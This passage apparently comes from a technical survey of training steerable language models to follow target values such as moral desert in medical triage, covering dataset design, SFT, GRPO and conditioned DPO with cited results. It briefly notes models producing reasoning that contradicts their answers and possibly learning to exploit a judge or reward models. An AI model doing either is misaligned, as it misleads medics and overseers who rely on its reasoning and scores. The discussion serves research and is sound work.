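Ravichandran and colleagues' thief case has another problem as training data. The thief has the worse injuries, so a high moral-desert target selects the less injured patient and a low target selects the more injured one. If most moral-desert scenarios follow this pattern, a model can get most of them right from the injuries alone. The developer would then have trained a setting for urgency instead of moral desert.

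The remedy is to vary merit and urgency independently, by writing versions of each scenario in which the more deserving patient's injuries are lighter than, equal to or worse than the other patient's.

| Injuries | Answer for high moral desert | Answer when merit is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| The thief's are worse | Treat the person who tried to stop the thief | Treat the thief |
| Equal | Treat the person who tried to stop the thief | No preference |
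| The other person's are worse | Treat the person who tried to stop the thief | Treat the person who tried to stop the thief |

Only the version in which the thief's injuries are worse gives a reversed pair. When the other person's injuries are worse, the correct answer is the same under both targets, so a developer who collects only reversed pairs would discard this version, even though it is the most informative one. A model that has learned "high means the less injured patient" would treat the thief here under a high target, and a model that has learned to favor the less deserving patient would do so under a low target. Training on this version corrects both errors.

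The gap in urgency between patients should also vary. Someone who cares strongly about merit might still treat a dying thief before a person with a sprained wrist. From scenarios with small and large gaps, the model can learn how much urgency a given target should outweigh, which matters especially for graded targets. The attribute definitions don't specify how large the gap must be for the answer to switch, so the developer has to ask the intended users or make an explicit choice. Hu and colleagues do not describe crossing merit with urgency, and its benefit for triage training has not been measured.

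Work on risk already uses a similar design. Some of Wang and colleagues' lottery pairs have equal expected returns and others have unequal ones, so the labels reflect both the size of the risk and the expected return given up to avoid it. Including cases where the gamble is the right answer also helps, because a model trained only on cases where the safe option is right may learn to prefer certainty no matter how much expected return it gives up. In Zhang and colleagues' preference pairs, the rejected answer is always the one with the highest expected payoff, so the pairs never penalize excessive caution. Dhoot and colleagues included worked gambles in their character descriptions, with half favoring the safe option and half favoring the risky one.

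### Attributes that overlap

Attributes can also be confounded with each other. In the ambulance case, swapping the robber for the clerk fits both low continuing care and high moral desert. A second version could put the clerk in the ambulance and leave the robber in the store, so that keeping the current patient fits high moral desert. With both versions in the data, the model can't use moral desert to predict the answer on continuing care.

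Other overlaps come from the definitions, so new scenarios can't fix them. Chen and colleagues define high fairness as treating people solely by medical need and urgency, regardless of their past actions, which is very close to low moral desert. Hu and colleagues' instruction for low utilitarianism lists fairness among the values that may override the greatest total benefit, so it partly overlaps with high fairness. A developer can narrow one of the definitions, for example by limiting fairness to group membership and social status, or merge the two attributes.

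To find such overlaps, the developer needs to label every option on every attribute, including attributes the scenario's author didn't have in mind. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* scores each answer on all 19 values. It uses a scenario to train a value only when exactly one of the two answers strongly expresses that value. With full labels, the developer can also calculate how strongly any two attributes correlate and write new scenarios for the most correlated pairs. The developer probably can't eliminate all correlation, because some values tend to favor the same actions. But each attribute needs some scenarios in which it and the attribute it most correlates with favor different options.

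### Splitting and balancing the data

Reversed pairs and crossed versions multiply the number of records without adding many new situations. For example, the 12 moral-desert scenarios, each with three levels of relative urgency and two targets, give 72 combinations. Leaving out the 12 combinations in which merit and urgency give no preference leaves 60, and presenting the options in both orders makes 120. The 12 scenarios therefore yield almost as many records as the whole triage dataset.

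Close variants make a random split between training and test data misleading. If a developer shuffles 124 records and sets 25 aside for testing, each test record has about an 80% chance that its reversed partner is in the training set. A model that has memorized the partner's answer can give the other one. High accuracy would then not show that the model can apply the attribute to a new case, because memorizing the scenario and learning to switch answers would be enough.

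To keep test scenarios out of the training data, the scenarios need to be split before any variants are created, and every version of a scenario, including paraphrases and reordered options, needs to stay in the same set. Adams and colleagues made sure that their training and test sets did not overlap. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* used about 10 of the 12 scenarios for each pair of values for training and kept the rest for choosing settings and final testing. OpinionQA needs to be split by question, because a random split of the 91,000 pairs would put nearly every question in both sets. Scenarios generated by the same language model also need to be checked for near-duplicates, since a model given the same two values a dozen times may return much the same story.

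A stricter split keeps a whole kind of question out of training and uses it only for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained on low-stakes questions and tested on questions with astronomically high stakes. Dhoot and colleagues left two-option menus with numerical probabilities out of their training prompts so that the test format would be new to the model. For triage, a developer might train on battlefield cases and test on road accidents.

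The training set also needs balance. If a developer uses all the triage scenarios unchanged, utilitarianism supplies 42 of the 124 records and protocol focus only six. Repeating the protocol-focus records seven times would equalize the counts, but the model might memorize the three situations they come from, so writing more scenarios is better. Adams and colleagues had a larger pool and used stratified sampling, which sets a minimum for each category. Their test set has at least eight examples for each of the seven levels of six moral values, and 8 × 7 × 6 gives the 336 scenarios in the table. They could not set the minimum higher because some levels had only eight examples.

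Superficial features of the answers need balancing too. If the answer for a high target always comes second, as it does in the six-casualty case, a model can learn that "high" means the second option. Putting each answer first in half of the examples prevents this. Length and style also need balancing, because the model imitates them along with the values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* found that training on short answers produced advice too brief to deal with the trade-offs, so it used GPT-4o to expand both sides of every pair into full advice. Expanding only the chosen answers would have taught the model to prefer longer ones.

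## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on labeled targets

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for steerability, the prompt contains the scenario, attribute and target value, and the model learns to produce the chosen answer. For *N* records, training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the loss

*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>, *v*<sub>i</sub>)

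where *x* is the scenario, *a* the attribute, *v* the target value and *y* the chosen answer, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model gives that answer. The loss is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of every chosen answer. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same formula without *a* and *v*.

In practice, *a* and *v* can be a sentence or two of text. Ravichandran and colleagues wrote prompts for moral desert that specify "a high emphasis on rewarding moral deservingness" or "a low regard" for it. They used this wording only for prompting, but it could also serve as training input. The training data would then include the thief case once with each wording, with opposite answers.

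If the developer left the target out of the prompt, those two records would have the same prompt and contradictory answers. The model would then minimize its loss by giving each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per record. With the target in the prompt, the loss can fall to zero, but only if the model's answer depends on the target. Dierking and colleagues note that when each prompt has a single fixed answer, the model minimizes its loss by giving that answer a probability of one. One-sided data therefore push the model toward certainty on that side.

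When different people give different answers to the same prompt and target, the model learns roughly how often each answer occurs. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen et al.) relies on this and notes that it holds for about one pass through the data, before the model starts to memorize. If 70 of 100 medics who weigh merit heavily would leave the thief for later, the model should learn a probability of about 70% for that answer. A system that has to make a decision can then take the most probable answer.

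Putting the target in the prompt achieves little if the answers don't change with it. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh et al., 2026) trained a model on math problems and then tested how well it stayed in character in role-play. The original model scored 3.19, and training on ordinary solutions lowered the score to 2.53. Adding a persona to each prompt but keeping the same solutions gave 2.88, while also having GPT-5-mini rewrite the solutions in the persona's style gave 3.31. Similarly, a triage dataset in which the right answer rarely depends on the target could teach the model to ignore the target.

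### Attribute scores in SteerLM

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the chip company Nvidia developed an early version of this method for general chatbots. They first trained a model on conversations that people had rated, so that it could score answers from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including quality, humor and toxicity. They used this model to score a much larger set of conversations, including many without such ratings. They then trained a second model to produce each answer from the prompt and the answer's scores, using the loss above with seven scores in place of one target. The user can choose the scores when prompting this second model.

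This method labels answers after the fact, so even a bad answer is useful. A rude reply is a correct example of high toxicity, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate it in every conversation. Dong and colleagues measured the benefit by having GPT-4 grade answers to 80 prompts. A model fine-tuned on all the rated conversations, but without the ratings, earned 79.7% as many points as ChatGPT-3.5. Adding the human ratings raised this to 96.2%, and the full method reached 104.2%. These models are all out of date, but the first two figures come from the same base model and conversations, so the ratings account for the difference. But most of the gain came from the quality rating, which almost every user would set to the maximum. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a benefit for attributes on which users want different settings.

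Raising the toxicity setting made the model's responses more toxic, but unevenly. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke bad behavior, an automatic toxicity rating averaged 0.063 at setting 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9, so more than half of the increase came in the first third of the scale. When asked for a joke, the model replied that it didn't know any at humor settings up to 6, and told one at 9. Training on numerical scores therefore doesn't guarantee that equal steps in a setting produce equal changes in behavior. Dong and colleagues warned that malicious users could turn up toxicity or violence, and suggested restricting which scores users can change.

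Scoring answers after the fact would let a developer train on records of real triage decisions, even though nobody stated a target when making them. Someone would still have to score each decision on attributes such as moral desert. Automatic scoring is risky because the value predictor Kaleido did no better than chance on fairness.

### Four ways to train on the same labels

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* is the most direct comparison of training methods for steerability. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to judge how a value bears on a situation (Value Kaleidoscope, about 174,000 training examples) and to pick a group's most common survey answer (OpinionQA, about 77,000). No scenario appeared in both training and test data.

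The simplest method, direct SFT, trained the model to output only the answer. Two others trained it to write reasoning before the answer, one using Value Kaleidoscope's "human-written" justifications and the other using the synthetic reasoning from GPT-4.1 Mini. The fourth method was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and answer. The reward was 1 if the answer matched the label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning.

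The reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same prompt, 16 in Llama's case. An attempt with reward *r* gets the score (*r* − mean)/(standard deviation), where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 attempts. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

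The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Llama, Value Kaleidoscope | Qwen, Value Kaleidoscope | Llama, OpinionQA | Qwen, OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted reasoning, no training | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Direct SFT | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| SFT on "human-written" reasoning | 78.7 | 79.4 | – | – |
| SFT on synthetic reasoning | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

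Direct SFT provided most of the improvement. On Value Kaleidoscope, it raised Llama's accuracy by 14.7 points over prompting, and reinforcement learning added another four. The Llama comparison is easier to interpret because the researchers list the same base model for all methods. For Qwen, they applied SFT to the base model but reinforcement learning to the instruction-tuned version, so the starting point could explain part of the difference between the two methods.

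Some of the gain from training also comes from learning which answers are common. Class-balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving each type of answer equal weight. On Value Kaleidoscope, GPT-4.1 without additional training had almost five points lower plain accuracy than the best trained model, but slightly higher class-balanced accuracy (72.3% against 71.9%). Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT is also larger in class-balanced accuracy. On OpinionQA, Qwen's plain accuracy was only 0.8 points higher with reinforcement learning than with direct SFT, but its class-balanced accuracy was 74.4% against 60.5%, evidently because SFT had learned the common answers much better than the rare ones.

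Training on synthetic reasoning did worse than training on answers alone. The researchers suggest this is because the loss averages over every token in the output. Synthetic reasoning is 100 to 200 tokens long, so a three-token answer might contribute only 2% of the loss. The justifications in Value Kaleidoscope are 20 to 40 tokens long, which would raise the answer's share to about 9%. GPT-4 probably wrote those justifications too, so length is a more plausible explanation than human authorship. Giving the answer tokens extra weight in the loss would be a simple test.

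Reinforcement learning also needed fewer labels. For Llama, it matched the other trained models with 10% to 20% of the examples on Value Kaleidoscope and 25% to 30% on OpinionQA. It didn't necessarily need less computing, though. Ten percent of the Value Kaleidoscope examples is about 17,400, and 16 attempts at each means generating roughly 278,000 pieces of written reasoning, whereas direct SFT on the full set processes 174,000 examples with very short answers. Even the reduced number of labels is far more than 62 triage scenarios can supply.

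### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

A model rewarded only for correct answers can give reasoning that doesn't support them. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan tested for this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the situation and Llama's reasoning, but not the value or group, and asking it to infer the answer. They counted Llama's reasoning as consistent if Claude reached the same answer as Llama.

| Llama 3 8B | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
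|---|---|---|
| Prompted reasoning, no training | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| SFT on "human-written" reasoning | 82.2% | – |
| SFT on synthetic reasoning | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 70.3% |

Compared with the untrained model, reinforcement learning lowered consistency by almost nine points on OpinionQA and left it unchanged on Value Kaleidoscope. On both datasets, consistency was well below that of SFT on synthetic reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning coming to include several points of view, which made its conclusion harder to identify. In 58.6% of the inconsistent cases on Value Kaleidoscope, Claude concluded that the value neither supported nor opposed the situation. All 20 inconsistent examples that the researchers read contained arguments from more than one side.

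This doesn't account for every problem. One of their sample outputs concerns diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. When asked about autonomy, Llama wrote that the one person had not consented. It then concluded that autonomy "supports the situation, but with some reservations", but gave "oppose" as its final answer. The label was also "oppose", so the training rule would give this output the maximum score, even though a medic who read only the reasoning would get the wrong recommendation.

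The researchers also ran 2,000 samples of reasoning from each dataset through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags offensive content. On Value Kaleidoscope, the share of Llama's reasoning that the tool flagged rose from 7.75% before training to 10.05% after reinforcement learning. This increase of 46 samples is probably too large to be chance. Nearly all the flags were for violence, which is common in the dataset's situations, and the tool flagged GPT-4.1's reasoning at a similar rate, 9.5%. On OpinionQA, the share rose from zero to 0.15%. The increase is small, but training could have side effects other than offensive wording. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), for example, measures whether fitting a model to a group's opinions makes it more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with the user.

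### Learning one population's priorities

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, tests SFT with no target in the input. It uses kidney-allocation decisions from 132 people, who each judged 40 pairs of patients differing in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers trained adapters on 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 examples in total, and tested them on the other ten. One version of the data required a choice between the patients, and another also allowed a coin flip.

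| Model | Forced choice, before → after | Coin flip allowed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% → 69.3% | 40.9% → 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% → 73.6% | 45.9% → 59.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.0% → 76.7% | 45.2% → 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% → 72.1% | 41.4% → 56.4% |

The trained models favored lighter drinkers more often and chose the patient with fewer dependents less often, as the human participants did. Training on a small dataset therefore changed the models' priorities. But a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the patients' attributes, reached 77.6% accuracy on forced choices from the same data. A language model has no accuracy advantage when six numbers capture all the relevant facts, so any advantage would have to come from cases described in ordinary prose.

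The models learned to express indecision, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. One would expect this from a loss that rewards matching frequencies, because a model can lower it by learning that people flip coins fairly often, even if it can't tell which cases will make a particular person hesitate.

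The task was difficult partly because the training pooled all 132 people without identifying whose decision the model was predicting. If one person puts age first and another puts dependents first, the model can only learn a compromise. Small neural networks, each fitted to 20 decisions from one person, predicted that person's other forced choices with 82.4% accuracy, while a similar network trained on the pooled data reached 76.6%. The two tests used different splits of the data, so the gap is only suggestive. Showing language models a person's 20 earlier decisions in the prompt didn't reliably help. Accuracy on forced choices rose from 58.5% to 64.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 60.5% to 57.2% for GPT-4o.

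The same data could probably support a steerable model, though the study didn't try this. A developer could use each person's choices to estimate how heavily they weigh age, drinking and dependents, then put those weights in the prompt as target values. Training would then use the conditioned loss, and a user could ask for priorities that differ from the average.

### Small datasets and answers without labels

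Reinforcement learning can lose its advantage when there is little data. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. There were only 48 training questions for each Swiss candidate and 67 for each American voter. Across three base models and three datasets, reinforcement learning alone did worse than SFT in eight of nine comparisons, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning was the best method in eight of nine. On the Swiss data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.4 with SFT, 55.1 with reinforcement learning alone and 66.9 with the combination, on a measure that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight.

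These models each represent one person or party and have no setting, but the reason to start with SFT is general, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a model already gives sometimes. If a model picks the right option for a low target 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no right answer and so provide no useful training signal. With SFT, every training example contains the right answer. This matters for triage because models often start with a strong bias toward the high option.

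Berdoz and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and up to one point for correct formatting, then subtracted one point for every 100 tokens by which the reasoning differed from a set length. A well-formatted wrong answer could therefore score as high as a correct answer that earned no formatting points. The simpler reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, avoids this problem as long as the model already produces answers that a program can read.

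Neither reward works when the model writes advice in prose instead of choosing between options. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of moral dilemmas for which experts listed points that a good answer should or shouldn't include. A small judge model, trained for the task, checks each answer against these lists, and the reward is the weighted share of good points in the answer minus the weighted share of bad ones. Part of the benchmark asks for reasoning under a named ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, which makes the theory a kind of target. On that part, the best training method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.45 to 0.76 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.49 to 0.74.

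The judge is the weak point. It was trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts and agreed with them 87% of the time on everyday dilemmas, but only 69% on questions with a named theory. It also appears to have scored the final tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write what this judge scores highly. The paper's other finding is more useful for steerable models. On moral questions, algorithms that simply maximize the reward did at least as well as those that keep a variety of good answers, contrary to the paper's expectation. That suits a model with a target value, because its answers should vary when the user changes the target but stay consistent once it is set.

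### When reinforcement learning is worth its cost

Direct SFT is a sensible first method for most developers. It takes little compute and works with an adapter and a few thousand examples. It suits decisions where the relevant facts are explicit and the target changes the answer in a regular way, as it could in the kidney cases.

Reinforcement learning is worth considering when a program can check the answer, the model already gets it right some of the time, and the case requires weighing several facts in writing before deciding. On Value Kaleidoscope, it cut Llama's error rate from 22.9% to 18.9%, removing about one in six errors. A developer has to weigh that gain against the compute needed to generate 16 attempts per training prompt, and a paragraph of reasoning for every decision once the model is in use. Needing fewer labels is a bigger advantage when medics have to supply them than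 when a formula can label any number of gambles.

The training prompts still need to include the target when using reinforcement learning. When Oh and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on math problems without personas, the role-play score fell from 3.19 to 3.06, and when they added personas to the prompts, it rose to 3.41. The correct answer in their experiment was the same for every persona, but with reversed pairs it depends on the target, so the incentive to use the target should be even stronger.

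Rewarding only the answer is not enough if medics will read the reasoning before acting on it. A developer could add the consistency test to the reward, giving an answer the full reward only if a second model can recover it from the reasoning. This would make training more expensive and could teach the model to state its conclusion more plainly without reasoning any better. Even so, a plain statement that matches the decision would be an improvement for a medic who has only seconds to read it.

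## Direct preference optimization conditioned on attribute values

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from the rejected answer in each record. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method without target attribute values. Adding them changes the mathematics very little, but the derivation explains several ways this training later goes wrong.

### Deriving the conditioned loss

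Let *x* be the scenario, *y* an answer, and *t* the target, which consists of an attribute and its target value. Suppose a reward *r*(*x*, *t*, *y*) measures how well the answer fits the target. In the thief case, treating the person who tried to stop the thief earns a high reward if *t* is high moral desert and a low reward if *t* is low moral desert.

A model that pursued only this reward could drift into strange or broken text. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training:

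maximize E[*r*(*x*, *t*, *y*)] − β KL(π(· | *x*, *t*) ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>(· | *x*, *t*))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

This problem has an exact solution for every scenario and target:

π\*(*y* | *x*, *t*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*, *t*) e<sup>*r*(*x*, *t*, *y*)/β</sup> / *Z*(*x*, *t*)

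Here *Z* is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of π\* gives β log *Z*(*x*, *t*) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*.

Nobody can compute *Z*, because it covers every text the model could write. DPO avoids it by solving for the reward instead:

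*r*(*x*, *t*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y* | *x*, *t*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*, *t*)] + β log *Z*(*x*, *t*)

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It sets the probability that the chosen answer *y*<sub>w</sub> beats the rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub> at σ(*r*<sub>w</sub> − *r*<sub>l</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). Both answers belong to the same scenario and target, so the terms with *Z* cancel. Putting the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in place of π\* gives the loss for one record:

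*L* = −log σ(β[log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*, *t*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*, *t*) − log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*, *t*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*, *t*)])

The cancellation works only if a record compares two answers under the same target. A developer therefore can't pair an answer produced under "high" with one produced under "low" and call one better. The reference model also receives the target in this formula. If it already partly follows the target, the penalty pulls the trained model toward the reference model's prompted behavior rather than its default behavior.

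### A worked example

For example, with β = 0.1 and a record with a high target, training might raise the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lower that of the rejected answer by 3. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The quantity inside σ, called the margin, is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622, or 0.474. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

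A record can have a positive margin even if the model still picks the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gave "treat the thief" about 3,000 times the probability of the alternative, a gap of 8 in log-probability. Training has reduced the gap by 5, to 3, so "treat the thief" is still about 20 times as probable. This record would count as correct in the "accuracy" that training software commonly logs, which is the share of records with a positive margin. It would be wrong under alignment accuracy, which depends on the option the model picks.

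### Why the target has to be an input

Leaving the target out of the prompt defeats DPO on reversed pairs, as it does supervised fine-tuning. Let *m* be the margin in favor of treating the person who tried to stop the thief. The high record has loss −log σ(*m*) and the low record has loss −log σ(−*m*). Because the model sees the same input both times, *m* is the same in both, and the average loss is

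½[−log σ(*m*) − log σ(−*m*)] = log(2 cosh(*m*/2))

The average loss is smallest at *m* = 0, where it equals 0.693. The worked example's margin of 0.5 would cut the loss on the high record to 0.474 but raise it on the low record to 0.974, for an average of 0.724. Without the target in the prompt, a model therefore does best by keeping the same difference in log-probability between the two answers as the reference model. With the target in the prompt, the margin can be positive for "high" and negative for "low", so both losses can fall.

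A loss of 0.693 is a useful benchmark in a training log only for balanced reversed pairs. If 70% of the records have high targets, a model that ignores the target can reach 0.611 by favoring the high answer. Training also needs records whose right answer is the same under both targets, and these let such a model reach an even lower loss. If they make up a third of the data and the reversed pairs are balanced, its average loss can fall to about 0.462, slightly below the 0.474 in the worked example. Developers should therefore log the loss on reversed pairs separately.

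### Graded targets

When the requested attribute value is a point on a scale, the reward can measure how close an answer comes to it. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines this reward as −(*g* − *s*)², where *g* is the requested score and *s* is the score a judge gave the answer. It then turns each ordinary preference pair into two records. One sets *g* to the chosen answer's score and keeps the original order, while the other sets *g* to the rejected answer's score and reverses the order, because the rejected answer now matches the request exactly.

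The same rule can label any target in between. Suppose one triage option scores 0.8 on moral desert and the other 0.3. The preferred option is the one closer to the target, so the label switches at the midpoint, 0.55. A target of 0.5 selects the second option and a target of 0.6 selects the first. Seven target levels give seven records from one pair of options. However, the loss doesn't account for how much better the preferred option fits, and at 0.5 and 0.6 the two options fit almost equally well. Dropping the records nearest the midpoint would avoid teaching the model a sharper distinction than the scores support.

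Zhang and colleagues applied their method to UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They put the requested score in the system prompt. The table gives Qwen2-7B's win rates in percent, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed competitor.

| Training | Score requested | Win rate |
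|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | – | 21.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 10 | 24.4 |
| DPO with reversed pairs | 10 | 31.2 |
| DPO with reversed pairs | 8 | 28.7 |
| DPO with reversed pairs | 6 | 25.6 |

The extra records alone don't explain the gain. When the researchers used half the prompts, which made the dataset as large as the original, the model still reached 29.6%. The win rate also falls steadily as the requested score falls, so the model responds to intermediate targets. But the researchers didn't measure whether an answer to a request for a score of 6 would score 6. The result is also for quality, which makes it weaker evidence for attributes such as moral desert, where users also need answers at the low end of the scale.

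Ordinary DPO sharply lowered the probability of rejected answers even when they were good, with scores of 5 or more. Reversed pairs also made this drop much smaller in the conditioned version, because every answer is the chosen one under some target. A steerable triage model needs this property because it must remain able to give either answer.

### Several attributes at once

With several attributes, the target becomes a list of numbers, which can be either levels or weights. A level is how much of an attribute the answer should show, while a weight is how much the attribute matters relative to the others. A user can request high levels of two attributes at once, but weights usually sum to one, in which case raising one lowers another. Weights also can't be negative, so a user can't use them to ask for the opposite of an attribute.

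Most multi-objective work uses weights and is usually evaluated by the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. An early example is Manyika's (2024) Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Steerable Alignment with Conditional Multiobjective Preference Optimization*, which used DPO to train one model to reproduce the range of trade-offs among several models that had each learned a single attribute. The attributes are qualities of text such as helpfulness and humor, and users choose the mix when they ask their question. Evaluators preferred the model's answers to those of the single-attribute DPO models and to those of SteerLM, the supervised method that puts attribute scores in the prompt. This suggests that the answers are good, but it is weaker evidence of steering, because a model can write better answers at every setting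 without following the setting closely, and an answer can easily be both helpful and funny.

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) also put the desired values in the prompt, as special tokens, and raised the probability of whichever answer matched them better. The method needs a score on every objective for every answer. Such data are scarce because researchers usually collect preferences for different objectives in separate datasets.

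Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, get around this by having the model write the answers during training. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw random weights for the objectives, rounded to one decimal place, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness.
2. Put the weights in front of the prompt as text.
3. Have the current model write two answers.
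4. Score both answers with a separate reward model for each objective. These reward models never see the weights.
5. Add up the weighted scores, mark the answer with the higher total as chosen, and apply the DPO loss.

The researchers trained two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on two tasks with conflicting objectives. The first was to be both helpful and harmless. The second was to write summaries that are both comprehensive and factually supported by the text, where factual support tends to favor short summaries. They tested 11 weightings of the objectives per task. The method gave better trade-offs than reinforcement learning with the same kind of prompt, repeated supervised fine-tuning, or averaging the parameters of specialist models trained with reinforcement learning. Averaging specialists trained with online DPO reached higher scores on each single objective but did worse at intermediate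 weightings, because each specialist was poor at the other's objective.

The same reward models supplied the training signal and produced these scores, so a model could have learned to exploit the reward models' errors. As a check, Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses at two settings, and the method's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than its competitors'. Leaving the weights out of the reference model's prompt did not change the results. They also caution that the weights influence the outcome but don't guarantee it. Because harmlessness is one of the settings, the method raises the question of which settings users should control.

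Online training, like reinforcement learning, depends on answers the model already gives, so it suits open-ended writing better than triage choices. If a model picks the right option only 1% of the time, two sampled answers will pick different options only about 2% of the time, a problem that hand-built reversed pairs avoid.

*COS-DPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, combines the losses instead of the scores, so the attributes don't need a common scale. It computes the DPO loss separately for each objective, takes a weighted sum, and averages over randomly drawn weights, which the model receives as an input. Suppose moral desert favors option A with weight *w*, and continuing care favors option B with weight 1 − *w*. If *m* is the model's margin in favor of A, the combined loss is −*w* log σ(*m*) − (1 − *w*) log σ(−*m*), which is smallest when σ(*m*) = *w*. The margin therefore changes smoothly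 with the weight, whereas the method of Gupta and colleagues switches the label once one option's total score passes the other's.

On a dataset of 83,400 entries with two objectives, one conditioned model matched 11 separately trained models. On Alpaca-7B, it scored 0.1689 on a measure of how much of the trade-off space the settings cover, compared with 0.1687 for the separate models, and took about 2.4 hours to train instead of 26. The measure uses the loss on existing answers, so it is weak evidence of what the model would write.

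### Reversing one value and keeping the others

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested a DPO design meant to change one value while leaving the others alone. They wrote 594 first-person statements, each endorsing one of Schwartz's ten basic values, such as achievement or security, and had a language model write an opposing statement for each. To weaken one value, they used the opposing statement as the chosen one in that value's pairs and the endorsing statement as the chosen one for the other nine values. They trained a separate adapter for each value, so the model never received the target value as an input.

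This study used DPO only as a comparison to its main method, supervised fine-tuning on survey answers. The model rated how much each statement motivates it, from 1 to 6. The training data changed the ratings for the target value to 1 and kept the model's original ratings for the other values. On new statements, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values changed by only 0.2 to 0.6.

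Nie and colleagues then ran a harder test, which was whether training would change moral judgments. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who values security highly would side with the writer, but someone who cares less about it might not. GPT-4o labeled the relevant value and the verdicts expected from people who hold it strongly (high-value) and weakly (low-value), and human raters found most of the labels reasonable. The score counts probability that moves to the low-value verdict as +1, to the high-value verdict as −1 and to the remaining verdict as +0.5. The table gives averages in percentage points.

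| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | +5.08 | +1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +10.58 | −3.59 |
| Qwen3 8B | +18.50 | +0.29 |

DPO barely changed the judgments of two models and moved the third in the wrong direction. Large effects cancel in Qwen's average, including +8.25 for universalism and −8.25 for achievement.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because supervised fine-tuning trained the models to rate statements, while DPO trained them to prefer one statement over another. The researchers also picked the DPO checkpoints by their margins on held-out survey pairs, and a large margin between two statements needn't affect a verdict about a loan. Keeping the original order for the other nine values doesn't leave those values unchanged, because every pair starts at a margin of zero and DPO lowers its loss by making the endorsing statement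 more probable than before. The training therefore weakens one value and strengthens nine, some of which may push the verdict in the opposite direction.

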